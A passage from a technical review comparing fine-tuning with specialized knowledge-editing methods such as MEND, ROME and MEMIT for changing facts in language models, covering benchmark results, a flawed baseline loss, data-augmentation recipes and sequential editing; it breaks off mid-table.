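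Training a single layer worked better than training the whole network when there were few facts to change, but the best layer varied. For 32 facts, it was the top layer in the model that had already trained on the original facts and the lowest layer in the model that had not. As the number of changed facts grew, the lowest layer became the best choice in the first model. Accuracy on the unchanged facts also fell as that number grew, which the researchers attributed to the limited capacity of one layer.

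To reduce forgetting, they also mixed unchanged facts into every training batch. With 512 changed facts, this lowered accuracy on the unchanged facts from 21.06% to 18.51% when they fine-tuned the lowest layer, and raised it from 14.71% to 15.30% when they fine-tuned the top layer. They attributed the poor result to imbalanced training, which went through the texts for the changed facts ten times but covered only about a tenth of the other texts.

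### The baselines in the three editor papers

The later papers moved from BERT to models that write text, and trained on a single prompt per fact. They used five baselines: FT, which is plain fine-tuning, and four others that each add one way of limiting the damage. Layer 0 is the lowest layer.

| Baseline | Loss | Weights trained | Limit on the change | Training stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT, in the MEND paper | −log p(new answer) | MLPs of the last three layers in GPT models | None | New answer on top, or 100 steps |
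| FT+KL, in the MEND paper | The same, plus a KL penalty | The same | KL divergence on unrelated inputs | At most 100 steps |
| FT, in the ROME paper | −log p(new object) | One down-projection: layer 1 in GPT-2 XL, layer 21 in GPT-J | None | Loss of 0.03 |
| FT-L, in the ROME paper | The same | Layer 0 in both models | 0.0005 per weight in GPT-2 XL, 0.00005 in GPT-J | Loss of 0.03 |
| FT-W, in the MEMIT paper | −log p(new object), over all edits together | Layer 21 in GPT-J | Weight decay of 0.0005 | Loss of 0.01, or 25 steps |

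FT+KL penalizes changes in the model's outputs. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* drops Zhu and colleagues' bound on weight changes because De Cao and colleagues had observed that keeping the weights close to their old values does not always keep the outputs close. FT+KL's penalty is the same locality term that MEND minimizes while its editor network trains. The paper calls FT+KL an "oracle" because this baseline is allowed to use the training set during editing, which MEND can't do.

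FT-L, which the ROME paper writes as FT+L, follows Zhu and colleagues' method of clamping each weight after each step to limit how far it can change. On GPT-J, the learning rate is 0.0005, about ten times the limit. Adam's first step changes almost every weight by about the learning rate, so the clamp cuts nearly all the changes to the same size. This removes most of the gradient's information except its sign for each weight.

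In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues replaced the hard bound with weight decay, a softer limit. Standard weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖², which pulls the weights towards zero, whereas Zhu and colleagues' bound keeps them near their original values. More edits need larger changes, so the best amount of decay depends strongly on the number of edits. Meng and colleagues therefore tuned it for 10,000 edits.

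### Single edits: MEND against fine-tuning

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* measures *edit success*, the average accuracy over the edit prompt and its reworded versions, so it combines efficacy and generalization. The researchers edited two GPT-style models to change how they continued Wikipedia passages. They also edited two versions of T5, a model that reads a question and writes an answer, to change their answers to zsRE questions.

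| | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights), text | GPT-J (6 billion), text | T5-XL (2.8 billion), zsRE | T5-XXL (11 billion), zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| FT+KL | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

MEND scored best on all four models and damaged the GPT models less than FT did. Editing GPT-Neo with FT raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 0.195, compared with 0.057 for MEND. Adding the KL penalty to FT cut its increase to 0.026, but fewer edits succeeded.

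According to the abstract, MEND is the only approach that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion weights. The main comparison includes one model of that size, T5-XXL, on which plain fine-tuning scored 0.87 and MEND scored 0.89. Both methods lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by less than 0.001. The researchers suspected that T5 had not finished learning to answer questions, so any further training might have helped it. If so, the test was easy for every method and gives little support to the claim about large models.

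On smaller models, the results varied a lot by task. With BART-base on zsRE, FT scored 0.96 for edit success and MEND scored 0.98. With distilGPT-2, a GPT model with 82 million parameters, FT scored 0.29 and MEND 0.86. FT's stopping rule may account for some of its failures, because training ended as soon as the new answer became the most probable one for the edit prompt. If the new answer led only narrowly, another answer could easily become more probable when the prompt was reworded.

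### Single edits: ROME against fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with these methods on 7,500 CounterFact records, restoring GPT-2 XL after each edit. The KnowledgeEditor and MEND results here are for versions trained on Wikipedia text, not on CounterFact.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
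| FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME leads by more than 22 points. The two fine-tuning baselines, FT and FT-L, have almost the same edit score. FT applies the new fact to most rewordings but damages neighbouring facts, while FT-L leaves neighbouring facts intact but often fails on rewordings. Both also beat the two older specialized editors, KnowledgeEditor and MEND.

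FT and FT-L differ mostly in how far the weights may move. A finite bound above 0.0005 might have given a better balance. Meng and colleagues searched for good settings, but they tried only three bounds and used 50 records. With so few records, a success rate near 50%, measured once per record, has a standard error of about 7 points, so the search could not reliably separate settings with similar scores.

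On GPT-J, across 2,000 records, ROME scored 91.5, FT-L 68.7, MEND 63.2 and FT 25.5, barely above the unedited model's 23.6. After a single edit with FT, the model got about nine in ten neighbour prompts wrong, and its text became repetitive.

Readers' judgments of the generated text agreed only partly with the probability tests. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with FT-L for 50 facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. In one example, the edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The models edited with FT and ROME both described him as a colleague of physicians. After the FT-L edit, the model switched between medicine and physics depending on the wording.

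ROME had no such lead on zsRE, where FT scored 99.6 for efficacy and 23.2 for locality, and ROME scored 99.8 and 24.2. A version of MEND trained on zsRE generalized better than ROME did. The edit score could hardly separate good editors on this benchmark, because with locality near 24, even perfect efficacy and generalization would give a score of only about 49. Meng and colleagues claimed only that ROME was competitive on zsRE, and their case against fine-tuning rests on CounterFact.

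### Ten thousand edits at once

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J with each method. The zsRE edit scores of FT-W and MEMIT below are calculated from their three components.

| | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalization | zsRE locality | zsRE edit score | CounterFact edit score | CounterFact fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
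| FT-W | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 50.8 | 85.8 | 619.9 |

FT-W beats MEND and ROME on both datasets but loses to MEMIT. On zsRE, MEND and ROME left the model worse than before editing. The comparison uses both methods far outside the range they were built for, since ROME writes one fact at a time and the MEND paper had tested at most 125 edits together. Meng and colleagues suggest that FT-W did better than MEND and ROME because it optimizes all the edits jointly.

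FT-W's low fluency is the strongest evidence against it. Fluency falls when a model repeats itself, and as Meng and colleagues point out, a drop from 622 to 294 means that GPT-J could no longer write usable text. The edit score of 67.6 doesn't reflect this because its three components only compare probabilities.

FT-W's efficacy on zsRE suggests that it hadn't finished training. An answer that isn't the model's top choice has a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69. If 30.4% of the edits failed, the average loss was at least 0.21, far above the stopping threshold of 0.01, so training most likely ended at the 25-step limit. More steps might have raised efficacy, but might also have damaged the text further.

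Fine-tuning also seems to stay more local when it trains on many facts together. On CounterFact, FT on layer 21 of GPT-J had a locality of 10.3 after a single edit, while FT-W on the same layer had 46.9 after 10,000. FT-W's weight decay probably accounts for some of the difference, but the number of facts may matter too. When the training prompts assign Glasgow to one organization and Lisbon to another, the model can't lower the loss by making one city more likely in every prompt, so it has to use the subject.

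### A faulty loss in the copies

*Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) used Meng and colleagues' re-implementation because Zhu and colleagues had not published their code. Other papers used the same re-implementation. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) used the unconstrained version with the same layers, layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) still used the constrained version, which it ran through EasyEdit, a software package that collects the code and settings of many editors.

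The FT-L baseline changed as other papers adopted it. Meng and colleagues had chosen layer 0 through a search, but *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes FT-L as training the layer identified by ROME's causal tracing. In this version, fine-tuning used a layer chosen for a different method.

A more serious problem lay in the loss. Suppose the new answer is "Windhoek" and the model splits it into two tokens, "Wind" and "hoek". The normal loss scores each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

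−log p(Wind | prompt) − log p(hoek | prompt, Wind)

According to *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, FT-L instead predicts all the answer's tokens from a single position, the last token of the prompt. Averaged over the two tokens, the loss is then

−½ [log p(Wind | prompt) + log p(hoek | prompt)]

Only one token can come next, so these two probabilities add up to at most 1. The loss is lowest when each is one half, and even then it is log 2, or about 0.69. It can never reach a stopping threshold of 0.03, so training keeps changing the weights until the steps run out. The finished model is as likely to begin its answer with "hoek" as with "Wind", and it has not been trained to predict "hoek" after "Wind".

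Yang and colleagues describe the fault differently. They say FT-L trains only on the last token of the answer, so the model would learn "hoek" but never learn to begin with "Wind". The two descriptions imply different losses. Both losses are correct for a single-token answer, but with either one the model doesn't learn to write a longer answer from start to finish.

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a corrected version, FT-M, and credits the idea to Damien de Mijolla. FT-M, or fine-tuning with masking, uses the normal loss on every token of the answer and leaves the prompt's own tokens out of the loss. Yang and colleagues compared the two versions on 1,000 edits, training on each fact until the model had learned it and then moving on to the next:

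| Model | Dataset | FT-L efficacy (%) | FT-M efficacy (%) | FT-M generalization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | zsRE | 0.0 | 75.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 0.0 | 80.0 | 52.6 |
| Mistral-7B | zsRE | 0.0 | 41.1 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | CounterFact | 0.0 | 59.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | zsRE | 0.1 | 58.7 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CounterFact | 0.1 | 67.7 | 25.6 |

FT-L learned almost nothing. It also did more harm than FT-M in most of these runs. On Llama 3 8B after the zsRE edits, for example, the average score on general tests was 15.0 with FT-L and 28.3 with FT-M. Yang and colleagues attribute FT-L's failure to its loss function. Some of the gap could come from FT-L's bound on the weights, since the FT-M settings in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) list no such bound. But a bound alone wouldn't normally reduce efficacy to zero, and FT-L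 still reached 99.1 in the ROME paper.

The fault doesn't explain why ROME originally beat fine-tuning. After FT edits to GPT-2 XL, the probability of the new object on the edit prompt exceeded that of the old one by 98.8 percentage points on average. The average could not have been this high if the loss had split the probability between several tokens on many records. ROME beat FT on locality and FT-L on generalization. The fault matters for later papers that edited newer models and reported fine-tuning scores near zero.

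FT-M corrected the loss function but left much of the rest of the setup unchanged. For example, *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types* trains one down-projection matrix with a learning rate of 0.0005 for at most 25 steps, the same rate and step limit that FT-W used in 2022. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), which edits facts given as longer passages of text, concludes that fine-tuning may have failed in earlier studies because of poorly chosen settings.

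### What the editors had that fine-tuning lacked

MEND's editor network trained on tens of thousands of example edits, about 68,000 for the Wikipedia task, while FT received one prompt and one answer. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* defines the task as editing from a single example, so anything MEND learned beforehand counts as preparation. It also argues that continued training on the original data takes more compute, needs permanent access to those data and still generalizes poorly. The FT+KL baseline tested fine-tuning with unrelated inputs. None of the three editor papers gave fine-tuning any reworded prompts, although MEND's own loss uses them to teach generalization.

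Zhu and colleagues trained on several sentences per fact where they had them. For FT-L, Meng and colleagues kept Zhu's bound but trained on only one prompt per fact, so it is not very surprising that FT-L generalized to only 48.7% of the rewordings.

ROME also used random texts before the prompt and statistics from Wikipedia, whereas FT trained on the bare prompt without any information about other text. Removing the random texts lowered ROME's score by only three points, so they can't explain its lead by themselves. They might help fine-tuning more, because it has no other protection against learning the exact wording.

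The choice of layer was fairer in the original comparisons than in the later copies. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for FT and argued that restricting it to MLP weights already gave it an advantage over "blind optimization". In the MEMIT paper they reused the layer from the single-edit case and trained only that one to keep the analysis simple. They reasoned that one layer must have enough capacity, since FT-W's efficacy on CounterFact was 99.4. But FT-W's weak points were locality and fluency, and high efficacy doesn't show whether training other layers would have improved those. In the MEND paper every method edits the same weights, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison may still be unequal, because the best layer for fine-tuning depends on the model and the number of facts.

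None of the three papers reports a search over the stopping point. In the ROME paper, FT trains until the loss reaches 0.03, which means the model gives a false statement a probability of 97%, while CounterFact only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one. A looser threshold might have kept efficacy high and damaged fewer neighbouring facts. It probably would not have closed the gap with ROME, which raised the new object's probability nearly as high as FT did and damaged the neighbours far less.

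Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding how a model stores knowledge, not as a practical way to train large models. For that purpose, they needed to show that changing one middle layer could write a fact that generalized without altering unrelated facts. Their search over layers and three bounds was not designed to find the best possible fine-tuning procedure, which that purpose did not require.

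## What happens when fine-tuning gets a better loss and better training data?

ROME and MEMIT beat versions of fine-tuning that trained on a single prompt per fact. In 2024, Gangadhar and Stratos were the first to directly challenge the view that fine-tuning is bad at editing. They kept ordinary gradient training and changed only the loss and the training data. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, their version had an edit score of 86.5, compared with 85.8 for MEMIT and 67.6 for FT-W, the fine-tuning baseline in the MEMIT paper.

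### The loss and the data

Their starting point is what they call naive fine-tuning, which trains the model on the whole sentence that states the edit. This loss has two parts:

−log p(sentence) = −log p(prompt) − log p(new object | prompt)

One of CounterFact's false facts is "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo". A loss over the whole sentence also trains the model to predict "TextEdit, a product of", which the edit doesn't change. Gangadhar and Stratos train only on the answer, "Nintendo". The fine-tuning baselines in the MEND, ROME and MEMIT papers already used this loss, so it can't explain an improvement over those baselines.

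The data are what set the recipe apart. Training minimizes

−Σ log p(o | π), for all pairs (π, o) in E, P and R

where π is a prompt and o is the object that should follow it. E holds the requested edits. P holds the same prompts and answers again, but with a short text in front of each prompt, which the unedited model generated. R holds facts that the edits should leave alone. Gangadhar and Stratos drew these at random from the benchmark's training split and removed every triple that the evaluation uses.

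They call the examples in P pseudo-paraphrases because only the text before the prompt varies. ROME uses random texts similarly when it computes a key. Pseudo-paraphrases suit CounterFact particularly well because, according to Yang and colleagues, that dataset's paraphrase prompts also start with irrelevant text.

A toy example shows what the facts in R contribute. Suppose a language model's log(P(Glasgow)/P(Ankara)) is a for any headquarters prompt, and a + b if the prompt names Gazi University. Before the edit, a is −2 and b is 0, so Ankara is always more likely. Gradient descent on the edit alone raises a and b by equal amounts. If it stops when a + b reaches 3, then a is 0.5 and b is 2.5, and Glasgow is now more likely for the Turkish Red Crescent as well. If the training data include the true headquarters of other organizations, those examples push a back down, so b has to rise further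 for the edit to succeed.

Gangadhar and Stratos supplemented each of the 10,000 edits with 20 other facts and 15 prompts with added text. This produced 360,000 training examples, only one in 36 of which was an edit in its original form. Training GPT-J with LoRA took two to three hours on eight GPUs, or 16 to 24 GPU-hours. MEMIT took longer to make the same number of edits, at 7.44 hours, but did not necessarily use more computation.

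### Which ingredient improves which score

Gangadhar and Stratos added the improvements to the loss and training data one at a time. They took the scores for the specialized editors from the MEMIT paper. This report uses their figure of 50.7 for MEMIT's zsRE edit score, though calculating it from the rounded components gives 50.8.

| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalization | zsRE locality | zsRE edit score | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | CounterFact edit score |
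|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 99.9 | 98.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.6 | 91.7 | 32.9 | 58.3 | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| + prompts with added text | 99.9 | 98.7 | 29.9 | 56.1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| + facts to preserve | 99.9 | 97.0 | 35.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
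| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

On CounterFact, training on the added text raises generalization by 30 points, and then including the facts to preserve raises locality by 34. Including those facts improves the edit score most, because locality was by far the lowest of the score's three components. The answer-only loss improves the edit score by only 1.5 points. It raises efficacy a lot but lowers locality slightly, which doesn't fit the idea that a more focused loss does less damage.

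The ablation tests the steps in only one order. It has no run that includes the facts to preserve but not the added text, and no run that combines both kinds of data with the whole-sentence loss. The answer-only loss might therefore have a larger or smaller effect when both kinds of data are present.

Fine-tuning's final CounterFact score is very close to those of the best specialized editors. PMET, which, like MEMIT, changes several adjacent layers, scores 86.2. Fine-tuning scores five points higher than MEMIT on generalization and slightly lower on locality.

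Most of fine-tuning's larger lead on zsRE, 62.0 against MEMIT's 50.7, comes from the way the benchmark measures locality. It counts correct answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning raised that figure from 27.0 to 35.6. The zsRE edits and the facts in R are all true facts in question form, so training on them probably made GPT-J better at answering this kind of question. If locality had stayed at 27.0, the edit score would have been 52.3, only 1.6 points above MEMIT's. The same caution applies to the claim that the answer-only loss beats MEMIT on zsRE without any extra data.

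Gangadhar and Stratos also tried training directly for CounterFact's test, which checks whether the new object is more probable than the old one. They added DPO (direct preference optimization), a loss that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The edit score fell slightly, to 85.5.

The researchers also tested the methods on 1,266 facts that had recently changed in Wikidata, with rewordings written by GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning scored 68.5 and MEMIT 67.3. The difference comes mainly from generalization (84.6 against 80.2), which suggests that the recipe also helps when the wording of the prompt changes. The test is a weak measure of locality, because the researchers took the locality prompts at random from CounterFact and the prompts had no particular connection to the edits. Even plain fine-tuning scored 44.5 on locality, compared with 45.3 for the unedited model.

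### Single edits

When Gangadhar and Stratos edited one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL, random facts gave too little protection. They instead used the 15 facts most similar to the edit, which they found with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that similar sentences lie close together. Their explanation is that fine-tuning is more sensitive to the choice of examples when it has few of them. The toy model suggests more specifically that 15 random facts may include none that share a relation with the edit, while 200,000 include many.

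Each edit took about 1.4 seconds. On zsRE the recipe scored 51.4 and ROME 47.9. On CounterFact it scored 83.1 and ROME 89.2:

| GPT-2 XL, single CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT, from the ROME paper | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with extra data | 98.6 | 87.3 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME led the best fine-tuning baseline by 22 points, but better data cut its lead over fine-tuning to 6. The recipe generalizes about as well as FT and is almost as local as FT-L, while each baseline did well on only one of these measures. ROME still generalized nine points better, even though the fine-tuning data now also included prompts with random text in front.

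### The damage to generated text

Gangadhar and Stratos also examined the text that the edited models write. They report its fluency, as the MEMIT paper does, and its consistency, which is how closely it resembles a reference text that fits the new fact.

| GPT-J, 10,000 CounterFact edits | Edit score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.4 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 52.8 | 626.1 | 31.0 |
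| Loss on the answer only | 54.3 | 563.6 | 6.1 |
| + prompts with added text | 63.7 | 550.7 | 4.7 |
| + facts to preserve | 86.5 | 352.0 | 5.2 |
| + Wikipedia text | 84.8 | 609.2 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

The version with the best edit score produces text that is almost as disfluent as that of FT-W, whose fluency was 294. Fluency starts to drop with the answer-only loss, likely because the model is trained on hundreds of thousands of examples to produce only a short name, whereas the whole-sentence loss also trains it to produce the words of the prompt.

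To restore fluency, Gangadhar and Stratos added the ordinary next-token loss on random Wikipedia articles, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the editing loss. Fluency returned almost to normal. The addition seems fair, since MEMIT also computes its statistics from Wikipedia. But it lowered the edit score by 1.7 points, leaving this version one point behind MEMIT.

Consistency also recovered only to the unedited model's level, while MEMIT raised it by more than ten points. By this measure, the repaired model's free text fits the new facts no better than it did before editing. The recipe caused a similar loss in single edits on GPT-2 XL, where fluency fell from 607 with plain FT to 557 and consistency fell from 40.5 to 15.2.

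### Is the extra data fair?

The most obvious objection is that R's facts come from the training split of the same benchmark, so they share relations and much of their phrasing with the locality test. MEMIT uses none of these facts and relies on statistics from general text to protect old facts. Someone editing a real model would first have to collect facts of the kind the edits might damage, and might guess wrong about which those are. Removing the evaluation triples prevents the model from memorizing the test, but it still trains on very similar questions.

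Specialized editors use extra data too. MEND trains on the benchmark's training split, as this recipe does, and still failed at 10,000 edits. In 2021, De Cao and colleagues tested KnowledgeEditor with and without paraphrases as additional supervision. ROME and MEMIT don't need such training, but the person making the edit has to specify where the subject is, which in fine-tuning has to be learned from examples.

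If the facts in R mainly make up for a method not being told which words are the subject, they should add little to an editor that is told. Gangadhar and Stratos tested this with SWEA⊕OS, an editor that caches altered input vectors for the subject's tokens. They ran 10,661 random facts through it in addition to the requested edits, keeping the vectors from the edits for the 392 subjects that appeared in both sets. The additional facts did not improve SWEA⊕OS's results.

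This result supports their explanation, but SWEA⊕OS was an easy case. A prompt about the Turkish Red Crescent doesn't contain the words "Gazi University", so the cached vectors for Gazi University shouldn't affect it, with or without the extra facts. MEMIT could well benefit from the extra facts because it changes weights that all prompts share. A more informative experiment would add the keys of the facts in R to the matrix C that MEMIT uses to protect old outputs.

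Giving every editor the same data isn't necessarily fair either. *FABLE* (2026) gave two rival editors, UnKE and AnyEdit, the same extra question–answer pairs as the FABLE editor, which is for facts that come as longer passages. On Llama 3 8B, UnKE became slightly better at detailed questions, but both rivals became worse at reproducing the whole passage. An editor may need a different design to benefit from extra examples.

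### Protecting facts with the model's own predictions

The facts in R don't have to come with correct answers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, combine the edit's relation with randomly chosen subjects and train the model to keep whatever it predicted before. For the Gazi University edit, this would mean prompts about the headquarters of other organizations. The loss is

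−log p(new object | prompt) + α · KL(new predictions ‖ old predictions)

They average the first term over versions of the prompt with random text in front and compute the second on the prompts about other subjects. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Their method, TNF-DA, uses a variant of causal tracing to select about 1% of the MLP neurons and trains only those.

They tested it on GPT-2 XL with 2,000 CounterFact edits, keeping only facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand:

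| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 96.8 | 70.0 | 30.7 | 52.5 |
| TNF-DA | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 87.7 |
| TNF-DA with random instead of same-relation data | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 77.4 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 95.1 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| MEMIT | 90.2 | 76.4 | 96.0 | 86.7 |

Using prompts with the same relation instead of random ones improved locality by 22 points, as the toy model predicts. ROME stayed ahead, again because it generalized better. Fluency was 615, close to ROME's 622, so protecting old facts doesn't have to ruin the model's text. Training on whole distributions of predictions instead of single correct answers may have helped, but so may changing only a few neurons.

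In a smaller test without the protective prompts, Zhou and colleagues found that adding random text before the edit prompt raised locality from 27.0 to 42.1 and generalization from 88.9 to 95.8. Varying the context seems to keep the model from tying the new answer too closely to one wording.

TNF-DA's results don't show what data alone can achieve, because they also depend on which neurons are chosen. Its edit score fell to 52.7 when the same number of neurons were chosen at random. The method also requires identifying the subject in the prompt, so it lacks one advantage of ordinary fine-tuning.

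### The recipe on newer models

Studies on newer models have mostly used only parts of the recipe. Yang and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with a fine-tuning method that trains on all the edits together in small batches, using one question–answer pair per fact. The edited model gave the new answer to 33.2% of the reworded prompts, compared with 48.5% for MEMIT and 39.9% for AlphaEdit. They noted that both of those methods use data augmentation to cope with irrelevant text before a prompt. When they gave fine-tuning the same augmentation, it generalized better than either. On this dataset, then, part of the apparent advantage of locate-then-edit methods came from their augmented data.

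The evidence on preserving old knowledge is less encouraging. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama 3.1 8B up to 3,000 facts it didn't know. For each new fact they added one or ten examples, either rewordings of the question or facts that the model already knew well. They then tested the model on 21,036 questions and counted how many it answered more or less reliably than before. These are the results for 3,000 new facts:

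| Extra examples per new fact | New facts learned (%) | Questions that got worse (%) | Questions that got better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 23.5 | 22.2 |
| 1 rewording | 97 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| 10 rewordings | 99 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| 1 known fact | 92 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| 10 known facts | 48 | 14.9 | 16.3 |

Adding known facts to the training data reduced forgetting, but with ten known facts per new fact, the model learned fewer than half of the new facts in the ten passes allowed. With 500 new facts, which the model learned almost completely in every run, the benefit nearly disappeared. Adding one known fact per new fact lowered the share of questions that got worse from 19.5% to 19.1%, while adding ten raised it to 21.3%.

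That is a much smaller effect than the 34 points of locality on CounterFact. The two tests measure different things, because Pletenev and colleagues checked a broad range of questions while CounterFact checks the edit's closest neighbours. They also selected their known facts at random, not for their resemblance to the new ones.

Adding known facts to the training data did reduce a more extreme failure, a loss of variety in the model's answers. After training on ten new facts and no extra data, the model gave fewer than half as many different answers as before, and it answered "Alençon" in 9,393 cases. Adding ten known facts per new fact restored much of the lost variety, but adding one per new fact did not.

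Adding ten extra examples of either kind per fact also caused a significant drop on MMLU. Pletenev and colleagues trained for ten passes in every run, so the extra examples meant eleven times as many training steps. Some of the damage may come from longer training at the same learning rate rather than from the examples themselves. They didn't test any specialized editors, so we can't tell from their study whether MEMIT or AlphaEdit would have done less harm.

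*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* reports that, for facts given as free text, a carefully chosen fine-tuning recipe called FT-UKE beat the specialized editors in all but one comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *AnyEdit++* (2026) now combines FT-UKE with its own way of dividing long texts into segments. *MuEdit* (2026) still uses the old baseline. It gives AlphaEdit the same task-specific reference samples as its own editor, but for fine-tuning it lists only the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0003 and 30 epochs per edit. Beating that baseline is weak evidence of how an editor compares with fine-tuning on good data.

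## Can fine-tuning hold thousands of edits?

Gangadhar and Stratos matched MEMIT by training on 10,000 edits at once. But facts change over time, so keeping a model up to date means adding new edits to a model that already holds old ones. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, loses many of its edits when it makes them one after another, and specialized editors often do worse. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT gradually lose earlier edits and other knowledge, and then abruptly break down.

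### Why later edits undo earlier ones

In a simple example, a layer has two inputs, one output w·k, and initial weights w = (0,0). One edit must give the key (1,0) an output of 1, and a second must give the key (0.6,0.8) an output of −1. Gradient descent on the first edit ends at w = (1,0). Gradient descent on the second then moves w along (0.6,0.8) until the second output is −1, at w = (0.04,−1.28). This lowers the first output from 1 to 0.04, almost erasing the first edit.

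The layer can store both edits, because w = (1,−2) satisfies them exactly. Training can find that solution if it keeps revisiting both edits. Each further round of fitting the first edit and then the second cuts the error on the first to 36% of its previous size, from 0.96 to 0.35 to 0.12 and so on. A method that fits each edit only once stops after the first round, when the error is still 0.96.

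Locate-then-edit methods have the same problem, although they compute their changes with a formula. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on the size of the edited matrix after t single edits, assuming that the keys and the gaps stay bounded. If the editor ignores earlier edits, as MEMIT does, this limit rises in proportion to t. If the editor includes the keys of earlier edits in its formula, as AlphaEdit does, the limit rises only with the logarithm of t, and if it optimizes all the edits jointly, the limit stays constant.

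These are worst-case limits, but the methods ranked in the same order when Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. Editors that ignored earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred. A version of MEMIT that protected earlier keys lasted until about 6,000, when the edited model's weights grew sharply and its accuracy on a sentiment test fell. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 sequential edits, but both worked when they made all 10,000 in one batch. For these editors, then, optimizing the edits jointly mattered more than the choice between MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

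### One fact at a time, or every fact in each pass

Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning got its bad reputation in much the same way. They examined the code of existing fine-tuning baselines and found that it typically trained on one edit until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it makes several passes (epochs) over the whole dataset and bases each weight update on the average gradient of a small group of examples (a mini-batch).

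To test the two differences separately, they first changed only the order of training and kept updating the weights after every single example. They made 1,000 edits with each of several fine-tuning methods, including FT-M and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives more of its trainable numbers to the matrices where they seem to matter most. These are the results on zsRE, where capability is the average score on five general tests:

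| Model and method | Efficacy, depth-first (%) | Efficacy, breadth-first (%) | Generalization, depth-first (%) | Generalization, breadth-first (%) | Capability, depth-first | Capability, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 3.3 | 69.7 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 23.5 |
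| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B, AdaLoRA | 2.5 | 88.5 | 2.4 | 74.7 | 25.4 | 41.3 |
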